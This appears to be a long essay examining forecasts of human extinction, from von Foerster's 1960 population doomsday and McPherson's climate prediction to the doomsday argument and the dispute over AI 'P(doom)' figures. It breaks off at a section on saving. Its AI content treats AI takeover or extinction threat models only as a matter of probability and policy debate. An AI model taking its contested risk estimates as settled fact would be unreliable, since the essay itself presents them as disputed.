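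An AI boom might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if AI brought new goods that kept extra money as valuable as it is today. Great uncertainty about growth could also hold rates down, since people save more when they fear losing out. Low rates are still evidence against a coming boom, but these possibilities weaken it. Someone who gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2041 disagrees with investors who could have made a lot of money by agreeing with her. That is a reason for her to lower the 90% somewhat, but a much weaker reason to change her mind about what superintelligence would do.

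## Earlier doomsday dates and the background rate of extinction

No predicted date for the end of humanity has yet proved correct. Many sceptics think this is reason enough to dismiss current forecasts about AI. The strength of their argument depends on why the earlier forecasts failed, and on what we can infer from humanity's long survival about dangers it has never faced.

### An infinite population on 13 November 2026

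In November 1960 the journal Science published an article that set doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a professor at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had collected 24 estimates of world population spanning two thousand years and found a curve that fitted them closely.

Animal populations usually level off when food and space run short. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with its problems and grows faster. In the simplest version of this idea, the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

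dN/dt = aN²

Under this equation 1/N falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, and on that date N becomes infinite. Exponential growth, by contrast, never reaches infinity. The curve that best fitted the 24 estimates was very close to the simple version:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The predicted population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The formula gives about 96 billion people at the start of 2025, with 1.87 years left, and about 62 trillion with one day left. The United Nations' estimate for 2024 was 8.2 billion, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

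The formula predicted population well for decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes the economist Javier Birchenall's essay on the article. Birchenall found that the formula beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the real population fell below the formula's prediction only around 1993.

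But the growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier, at about 2.3% in 1963. The formula implied growth of only about 1.6% that year, so the real population at first ran ahead of it. In 1974 there were four billion people, half a billion more than the formula gave. Population growth was already slowing, but the formula's figure took two more decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was accurate long after its main assumption had failed.

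The assumption failed because von Foerster had misunderstood the cause of the growth. The demographer Dean Spears explained in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that populations had grown mainly because fewer children died, not because people were having many more. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Contraception, city life and better education for women lowered birth rates further. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told the magazine that von Foerster had described population growth correctly, but just as the pattern was ending.

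Von Foerster and his students gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. The margin covered the scatter of the population estimates around the curve but left out a much larger source of error, the possibility that the curve would stop applying. Birchenall gives an older example of the same mistake. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Stone Age would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

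The article is a better test of extrapolation than of anyone's belief in extinction. Its subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and it gave no probability for that condition. The date was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in the infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that he had trained as a magician, and that in an early plan for the article humanity would "choke" to death instead of being squeezed. But he defended the mathematics in earnest when critics wrote to Science, and he seriously proposed halving the birth rate. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

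### Ten years to live, from 2016

During a lecture tour of New Zealand in November 2016, Guy McPherson, a retired professor of conservation biology at the University of Arizona, said, "I can't see humans existing within 10 years" (Waters, 2016, *Prof's prediction*). He blamed climate change and said nothing could be done. An opinion column in the NZ Herald noted that he had previously expected extinction around 2030. The ten years end in late 2026, with the world population at about 8.3 billion.

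The climate scientist James Renwick heard Guy McPherson speak and described the reasoning behind his forecast in *Guy McPherson and the end of humanity (not)*. According to Renwick, McPherson relied largely on a pseudonymous blog post that predicted about 10°C of warming within a decade by adding up several effects. The post started from the global temperature of February 2016 and added 0.8°C for warming before 1900 and warming that was already unavoidable. It then added 2.5°C for the loss of sunlight-reflecting air pollution if industry collapsed, 1.6°C for the loss of Arctic ice, which also reflects sunlight, and 3.5°C for extra water vapour, methane from the seafloor and other feedbacks. The forecast was also based on the claims that warming on this scale had accompanied mass extinctions in the distant past and that the world's nuclear reactors would melt down.

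Renwick found errors at almost every step. February 2016 had been the most abnormally warm month on record, several tenths of a degree above the average for the year. The best estimate for the effect of removing pollution was about 0.25°C, a tenth of the figure in the post. The 1.6°C for lost ice might be right for the Arctic but not for the whole planet. The geological record held no clear evidence that 10°C of warming in ten years was possible. McPherson also placed most of the atmosphere's water vapour above six kilometres, when most of it is in the lowest few.

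In response to critics in general, McPherson told Waters that other scientists were specialists who did not consider the whole Earth system. In the interview that Grabien's *Scientist on Global Warming* quotes, he also said that people have difficulty "coming to terms with exponential change". Both remarks could be true, but neither justifies a figure that is ten times too large.

Renwick wrote that another ten years of business as usual could threaten hundreds of millions or even billions of lives. But he disagreed with McPherson about how fast the climate could change and whether anyone would survive.

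The current AI forecasts have much more support among researchers in their field than McPherson's had. He was far outside mainstream climate science, whereas about a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25% or more. Renwick could check McPherson's figures against measurements of the atmosphere, but nobody can measure a superintelligence, so a high AI forecast is harder to refute, though no better supported by evidence.

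### A nuclear forecast, and one that changed in retelling

In December 1960, a few weeks after von Foerster's article, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an audience in New York that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty, though he was not predicting extinction. He assumed that the great powers would reach no agreement on nuclear weapons and that more countries would acquire them. China tested a bomb in 1964, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to stop most kinds of testing, and in 1968 countries began signing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. No nuclear bomb has gone off by accident or in war since Snow spoke.

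Snow was wrong to be certain, but the danger may still have been large. Within a month of his speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. The Cuban missile crisis followed in 1962. Even if the chance of an explosion that decade had been one in three, it would still have been more likely that none occurred.

Another well-known forecast has been misreported as a prediction of human extinction. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to the end of the century. Civilisation could collapse and leave billions of people alive. Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) nevertheless cites Rees for "a 50% probability of human extinction by the year 2100", and compares this figure with Simpson's own estimate, which is about extinction. Even a 50%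 probability of extinction by 2100 would come to only about 10% in fifteen years, if the risk were constant.

### What failed forecasts show about the next one

Past false alarms weaken one kind of evidence for extinction, the mere fact that experts are warning of it. Suppose a reader who has not studied AI gives extinction a 5% probability, then hears that experts are predicting it. If she thinks experts would give such a warning in 95% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, the warning should raise her probability to 33%. If the history of false alarms persuades her to change that 10% to 60%, the warning should raise her probability only to about 8%.

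The false alarms have much less bearing on whether the reasons for a warning are sound. McPherson's mistake about air pollution has nothing to do with whether an AI would seek power. Someone who has studied the arguments for AI risk should judge them directly, and the warning then adds little further evidence.

An earlier failure matters if the new forecast repeats the mistake. The trends behind the dates for superintelligence, such as METR's time horizons, could break as population growth did, perhaps well before the totals look wrong. But the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't come from extending a trend, so von Foerster's failure is no evidence against it. Anyone who builds a forecast from several parts could repeat McPherson's mistake of choosing a high figure at step after step.

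Some forecasts of disaster fail because people act on them. In November 2026 researchers met in Vienna to mark von Foerster's date, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that they discussed acid rain and the ozone layer. Alarming predictions about both led governments to cut pollution, so the scientists who made them should not be faulted because things turned out better than they predicted. Von Foerster probably deserves less credit, because birth rates were falling for other reasons. Spears thinks they would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies that fear of overpopulation inspired in China and India.

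A warning can also increase the danger it describes. Some people fear that frightening claims about AI make it look more powerful, and so strengthen the case for investing in it. Anyone making an unconditional forecast has to allow for both effects.

### The natural rate of extinction

Another way to judge a forecast is to ask how likely humanity would be to die out in a given year if nobody invented anything dangerous. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on this rate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), starting from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

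If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is r, the chance of lasting that long is

(1 − r)^200,000

If the risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they concluded that the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The 10% is the chance of surviving this long at that level of risk, not the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. The same calculation for the genus *Homo*, which has existed for roughly two million years, gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year.

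This method is useful partly because it does not require a list of dangers. The survival record covers asteroids, enormous volcanic eruptions, natural diseases and anything else that was present all along, including hazards nobody has discovered. Over fifteen years, a risk of one in 87,000 a year adds up to 0.017%. The sixty-percent forecast implies a yearly risk about 5,000 times as high, so practically all of that risk has to come from something new.

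Humanity's long survival is almost no evidence about the risk from new technologies, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall themselves pointed out. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. Applying the same 10% standard to that period allows a yearly risk of up to 2.8%, or 35% over fifteen years. For the four years since the release of ChatGPT, the limit is 44% a year. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there is no record of surviving one. Humanity's long survival therefore cannot rule out a high risk from AI, but the short record with AI is not evidence that the risk is high.

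### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate the risk of extinction from every cause at once, including technologies nobody has invented, based on how far through human history we are likely to be. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott first tried this kind of reasoning on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it. If nothing was special about the timing of his visit, he had a 50% chance of arriving in the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, between a quarter and three quarters of its life had passed, and it had between 2.67 and 24 years left. It fell twenty years later. Scientific American also describes a test in which Gott predicted, in 1993, when 44 Broadway shows would close. By the time he published a book about it in 2001, 37 had closed, all within his limits.

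To apply this to humanity, Simpson counts births. About 100 billion people have been born so far, give or take a factor of three. Assume that your place in the order of all human births, past and future, is random. If r people have been born up to now, the chance that no more than B others ever will be is

B / (B + r)

At about 140 million births a year, fifteen more years would add 2.1 billion. With r at 100 billion, this gives a 2.1% chance that humanity ends within that time. Allowing for the uncertainty about past births raises the risk to roughly 0.2% a year, which is 3% over fifteen years and 13% by 2100. The calculation concerns extinction, but in the abstract Simpson calls the 0.2% a "global catastrophic risk", a term that usually includes disasters with many survivors.

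The argument puts only a loose limit on the more distant future. In Scientific American's version, there is a 95% probability that humanity has no more than about 17,100 years left at current birth rates. The yearly risk falls over time because each year of births makes humanity's past longer compared with the years ahead.

Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument on the grounds that you were more likely to be born if human history is long, because a longer history has room for more people. You are a thousand times less likely to be among the first 100 billion people in a history of 200 trillion than in one of 200 billion, but the longer history also has a thousand times as many people you might have been. The two effects cancel out, leaving no reason to expect an early end. Simpson replies that a universe could contain more people by having many short-lived civilisations instead of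 longer-lived ones, and that this would make it more likely that someone is born as early in a civilisation's history as we apparently were.

The answer also depends heavily on what one counts. If we count years instead of births, and humanity has existed for 200,000 years, the formula gives a 0.0075% chance of extinction in the next fifteen years. Counting from the first nuclear weapons gives 16%, and counting from the release of ChatGPT gives 79%. Simpson rules out calculations like the last two, because there is always a recent event to count from, and choosing one afterwards guarantees a short past and a gloomy forecast. He has a good point, and it applies to anyone who argues that humanity must be near its end because powerful AI is so new.

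At best, the 3% is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the dangers ahead. By Bayes' rule, raising it to 60% would require evidence that is about fifty times more likely if extinction is coming than if it isn't.

### Survivors always observe survival

Both the list of failed doomsdays and the 200,000-year record come from survivors. If an extinction forecast had ever come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how this affects the historical record and named the effect the anthropic shadow.

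If half of a hundred inhabited planets suffered an asteroid strike with a 90% chance of killing all intelligent life, we would expect observers to survive on the fifty planets without a strike and on five of the others. Only five of those 55 planets, or 9%, would have a past strike in their records. Scientists who pooled the records of all 55 would badly underestimate the strike rate, which was 50% across the original hundred.

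Survival can be evidence of safety, even though survivors will observe it however great the danger was. The philosopher John Leslie illustrated this with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. She could not have observed her own death, but it would be foolish of her to conclude that her survival needs no explanation. It would be very unlikely if the marksmen were trying to hit her and quite likely if they weren't, so it is strong evidence that they meant to miss.

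Leslie's reply works best for forecasts with a date, because people can state a probability of survival beforehand, as in the earlier comparison of forecasters in 2041. For the same reason, a list of past extinction forecasts is informative even though it can contain only failures. If five forecasters had each given a 60% chance of extinction in a different period, and all five had been right about the risk, humanity would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving all five periods.

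The reply is less secure for the distant past, since nobody 200,000 years ago stated a probability that later survival could test. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their limits much. Their figures also agree with how long other mammals and extinct human species typically lasted. We can study those species even though they died out, so their record doesn't depend on our survival in the same way.

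The shadow also shrinks quickly as disasters become less deadly. If each asteroid strike had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, 45 of the 95 planets that still had observers would have a strike in their record. That is 47%, close to the true rate of 50%. Snow's forecast was about explosions that nearly everyone would have survived, so survivorship cannot explain why there were none. Nearly everyone would also survive an AI accident that killed thousands or even millions of people, so survivors will be able to use the frequency of such accidents as evidence.

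## Whether such numbers carry information

Forecasters have no past human extinctions to count, and tournaments have not shown whose judgment about extinction is better. Some critics therefore argue that the published probabilities contain almost no information about the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They objected only to governments acting on the numbers and accepted that such forecasts might help companies and other private decision makers.

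Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability with no method behind it cannot justify a government in restricting people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. Their standard, which comes from political philosophy, is that a government owes the people it restricts a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs a reasonable person could reject.

### Three ways to support a probability

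An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have suggested the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

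A tested theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but scientists can estimate the risk. They work out how often large impacts should happen from thousands of observed small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison is much less reliable than the physics of asteroids and has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

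That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a person who predicts elections well has not shown that she can predict an alien landing. They also point out that careful people disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the participants' written reasons the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

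Even a long, good forecasting record cannot show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, by Brier score, that the rival is worse.

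This objection is strong against a 1% forecast, but it doesn't extend to a 60% forecast. If a forecaster gave 60% to rare events in general, others would soon notice, because most of those events would not happen. In the thought experiment, she avoids detection only if she exaggerates just the risk of extinction. The critics then have to rely on their other point, that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction.

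Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but their third reason is less convincing. The logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster might report a probability towards the high end of what she believes. But after extinction no forecaster would be left to penalize under either score, so the incentive could inflate only forecasts of disasters with survivors.

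### The restatement of September 2026

After Coxon's resignation, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay on AI as Normal Technology with a new preface, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They kept their central claim and wrote that current estimates are "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024", but didn't examine any of the newer estimates. The preface mostly clears up misunderstandings. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they support numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute project that surveys experts about AI. They are addressing people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers.

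When the institute checked the tournament's short-range questions after the 2024 version appeared, superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate. This weakens a remark in that version, which said that anyone who put any trust in the estimates should prefer those of the forecasting experts, because specialists usually forecast worse.

The preface adds a broader complaint that the culture around P(doom) harms AI safety by concentrating attention on superintelligence. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, develops this complaint and calls the warnings sincere but wrong. It accepts calculations of expected harm for pandemics but rejects them for AI extinction. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most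 countries. Treating the two risks differently is consistent with the authors' argument, since pandemics have happened many times and human extinction never has.

### Expressing a belief and persuading others

People in this debate often fail to separate whether a number expresses someone's belief clearly from whether it should change anyone else's. If a stranger says he is 70% sure that there is gold under your house, you know exactly how confident he is but have no reason to start digging. His beliefs have to be consistent with one another, but Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that they need not match the world.

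A person's estimate of the risk of extinction should change your mind only if it depends on facts you don't already have and would have been different if the danger were different. If she would say 60% whatever happened in AI research, her answer is evidence only about her.

In a BBC interview, Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Calling a number "not unreasonable" is weaker than adopting it, because he could consistently have said the same of 3% or 30%. Listeners learn that a man who knows neural networks as well as anyone sees no good grounds for dismissing the danger, but he gives them no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 20%, and doesn't claim to have one.

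He lowered his own figure from over 50% to 10–20% to allow for the views of other people who, by his account, cannot estimate the risk either. Averaging several poor guesses cancels errors that point in different directions, but not any error that all the guessers share, and nobody knows how large that shared error is. Shendruk (2026) goes further in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writing that an average of baseless numbers is just another baseless number. That is too strong unless the guesses contain no information.

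People can mistake a guess for a measurement because of the speaker's job. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears "10%" from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, and takes it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Hubinger is an expert on one part of the question, the difficulty of controlling AI, but he has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a crisis or how hard it is to kill everyone. In the same post as his number, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He is in an excellent position to know that, and it should probably influence a reader more than his 10% does.

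### The case for using numbers anyway

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), published a month after the original essay, defended probabilities for events that have never happened. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. When an analyst asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant, their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor had written of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but a reader cannot tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Paul Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk", which Chivers quoted, is similarly vague, though it comes from the other side of the debate.

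Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this point with an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which astonished experts. They concluded that people turn vague fears into numbers and then back into vague fears. But the example also supports Hickman, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have learned that she put the chance of catastrophe at about one in seven.

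Numbers also let other people find inconsistencies in someone's beliefs that words such as "tiny" and "worrying" would hide. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of later believing one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to today's forecast, which is already ten times the sceptic's starting figure. A tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent.

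Hickman's main evidence that forecasts can work without an obvious reference class is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus asked about in December 2021. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary ranged from calling an invasion a "distinct possibility" to ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February, so a reader following the estimate would have had more warning than one trying to reconcile the headlines.

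These arguments answer the call to "cut the charade of quantification", since words usually express a belief less well than numbers do. They are weaker against the charge that the numbers are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that one can in principle give a unique event a probability, but object that nothing supports these particular probabilities. The Ukraine question, by contrast, was settled within eleven weeks and concerned wars and troop movements, about which forecasters had plenty of experience. Hickman also proposes trusting people who have predicted AI progress well, but in the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about extinction.

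Her argument is stronger when she asks the critics for their own numbers. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast. She asks how much the risk would increase and what range of risks a good policy should suit.

### Acting without a trusted number

Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety whether or not anyone can estimate the risk. One reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that any ranking of priorities implies a judgment about likelihood, even if the person ranking them insists she is simply uncertain. Another used an example that probably comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we learned from a very reliable source that aliens would arrive in twenty years, but knew nothing else about them, we would have no reference class and little theory, yet it would be absurd not to prepare.

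The example shows that a lack of data doesn't excuse inaction, but Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that it did. In the example, the aliens are also certain to come, whereas people disagree about whether superintelligence will. The example therefore doesn't answer the critics' objection to the numbers, although people still have to choose a policy.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he doesn't know how worried to be. He nevertheless agreed to advise a new institute that brings mathematicians into AI safety. He reasons that if they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is more than eight million lives.

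The calculation is correct and doesn't include the size of the risk, but that size affects whether a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is believable. If the risk is 60%, the mathematicians would have to remove 1/600 of it. If it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for 2100, they would have to remove more than a quarter. Someone can therefore join Gowers without choosing an exact number, but needs a rough idea of the range.

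### Confident low estimates

Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on the original essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small. He agreed that the forecasts were unreliable, but asked how the critics could then be so sure that restrictions were unnecessary and even dangerous. The critics wanted policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and he asked whether governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies would help if the risk were high.

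Other sceptics are open to the same reply. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions. A Los Angeles Times columnist drew on his views in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) to argue that AI is not about to wipe us out. That is also a forecast, and a more confident one than Vermeer's colleagues made when they wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". The philosopher Carissa Véliz has written that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". Yet in the same passage she judges the superforecasters' low figures probably closer to the truth, and she would have no basis for that judgement if we were clueless.

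*Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes starting from a probability of zero, because human extinction has never happened, and also calls forecasts beyond about five years almost useless for policy. Together these points would reject a 60% forecast for 2041 as worthless but accept a forecast near zero for the same year. Humanity's long survival can't justify treating the two forecasts differently, because almost none of that time included advanced AI.

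Critics rightly point out that ignorance doesn't make every claim moderately likely. Having no theory of alien behaviour is no reason to give a 30% chance to an alien landing next year, and most frightening stories that anyone could invent deserve a probability close to zero. But an alien landing is a poor comparison for AI extinction, because several companies are spending enormous sums on building the AI systems, and some of the people building them say they cannot yet control the result. These facts don't establish a probability of 60%, or even 10%.

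Narayanan and Kapoor also defend their one-sided scrutiny of high estimates by appealing to the burden of proof. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers and answer worries about exaggeration. This is a reasonable principle of government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. The principle can also apply to those who create the risk. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. A company that exposes everyone to a danger they didn't accept could owe them a justification for believing that the danger is small.

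### A range instead of a point

A forecaster who distrusts any single number can give a range, such as 1% to 60% for extinction within fifteen years. She should explain what the range means, since it could describe how much well-informed people disagree or where she thinks her own estimate might end up if she learned much more.

If she means the second, the range still implies a single credence, which depends on how likely she finds each part of it. If every value between 1% and 60% seems equally likely, the average is 30.5%. If 1–2% seems as likely as 30–60%, and the same holds for every other doubling, the average is about 14% and the middle value is about 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the average, though the middle value may be closer to what people mean by their true belief. The average is the better guide for decisions, as it was with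 Bates's survey.

Some decisions are the same whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 60%. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth but have drawbacks equivalent to losing a million lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would save 8.3 million lives on average if the risk is 1%, and about 500 million if the risk is 60%. The measure is worth taking in both cases, so people can agree on it without agreeing on the probability.

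Suppose a complete ban on advanced AI would remove the risk of extinction entirely but delay medicines that would have saved 200 million people. If we count only people alive today, the ban is worthwhile when the risk is above 2.4%. At 1%, it causes more than twice as many deaths as it prevents, and at 60%, it prevents 25 times as many as it causes. We therefore can't use a range of 1% to 60% to decide whether the ban is worthwhile.

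Someone who has to choose anyway could use an average, either 14% or 30.5%, and support the ban. But the result depends almost entirely on the top of the range. If the range were 1% to 3%, the average would be about 2%, and she should oppose the ban. A range shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because critics of high forecasts think the evidence doesn't support the top of the range and would not accept her calculation.

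Even a range as wide as 1% to 60% carries information, because it excludes both a one-in-a-million danger and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty. To narrow it, one reader of AI as Normal Technology suggested giving a range for every assumption behind a forecast and checking which one changes the result most. The result would be no more trustworthy than the assumptions, but researchers would know which assumption to study first.

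### Complaints about P(doom)

Much of the criticism concerns the term "P(doom)", which people usually attach to a number without giving an event, a date or a condition. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a post by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and asks what outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction. Benthall also complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. Risk analysts normally specify the hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, but people often give a P(doom) without specifying any of these.

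Shendruk's article has a table of well-known people's P(doom)s, with no dates or definitions. It gives 10–30% for Elon Musk, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 0% for Sam Altman. Altman's entry would be true even if he thought the chance was one in a trillion. Shendruk also repeats the common mistake of giving Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

The missing condition also causes a problem that another reader of AI as Normal Technology explained with asteroids. If astronomers were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be almost zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk without human intervention. That is hard to do for AI, because companies try to make their systems reliable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what "no safety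 work" would mean. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but a forecaster can still give a separate number for each possible response, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

Critics also suspect that people choose a P(doom) to show which group they belong to. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high number has become a way to signal commitment to AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks AI researchers for introducing themselves by number: "I'm an under 10% guy; I'm an over 10% guy; I'm a 50+ guy!" Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates starts serious conversations or helps people avoid them. None of these critics measures how common this is. A number chosen to show membership in a group is almost worthless as evidence, because it can be predicted from who the speaker's friends are.

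There is still a case for keeping the term "P(doom)". It is short and familiar, and a listener who hears "my P(doom) is 20%" can ask what counts as doom and by when. A person who has published a number also has to explain any change to it. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year and gives reasons for it. The change is informative, although the decimals are far more precise than anyone could justify. The rise multiplies the odds by six, so Robins is in effect claiming that the year's events were six times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Readers can examine the same events and dispute that claim.

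*My AI vibes are shifting* lowers its estimate from about 5% to 1%, a roughly fivefold drop in the odds, and describes the figures as vibes after half an hour's work. A reader asked why the listed considerations added up to such a large drop. Saying only "I'm less worried now" would probably not have prompted that question.

Harford describes an attempt to replace P(doom) with forecasts of events that people can observe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, is helping to run a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems estimate the probability of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Researchers should soon be able to check the forecasts for smaller disasters against events. Applying the results to extinction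 would require a rule for extrapolating from small disasters to large ones, like the one asteroid scientists use for impacts. Nobody has found such a rule for AI, and if Soares is right to expect few warning shots, there may be too few medium-sized disasters to derive one.

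## What the forecast would imply for saving, study and children

Someone who accepts a 60% chance of extinction within fifteen years has to prepare both for probably being dead by 2041 and for a 40% chance of living into old age, when she will need whatever she has saved and learned. The forecast gives her a reason to spend some money sooner but little reason to stop saving. How it affects her decisions about study and children depends on other facts and on her values.

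### Expected years of life

Take a thirty-year-old who would otherwise live exactly fifty more years. Assume that the yearly risk of extinction is a constant 5.9% until 2041 and zero afterwards. Her chance of still being alive after t years of that period is 0.4^(t/15), and on average she will live through 15 × 0.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 9.8 of the fifteen years. She has a 40% chance of living the thirty-five years after that, so her expected remaining life is

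9.8 + 0.4 × 35 ≈ 24 years

Under the forecast, her remaining life expectancy falls by 26 years, a little over half. She could expect 20 more years if all the danger came tomorrow, and 29 if it all came at the end of the period. Older people would lose fewer years. A 65-year-old who would otherwise expect 20 more years would still expect about 12.

The 24 years is an average across two very different outcomes. In this example she either dies before forty-five or lives to eighty, and she is more likely than not to be dead in a little over eleven years. If she arranged for her money to run out at fifty-four, she would either leave much of it unspent or be destitute for twenty-six years.

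### How much to save

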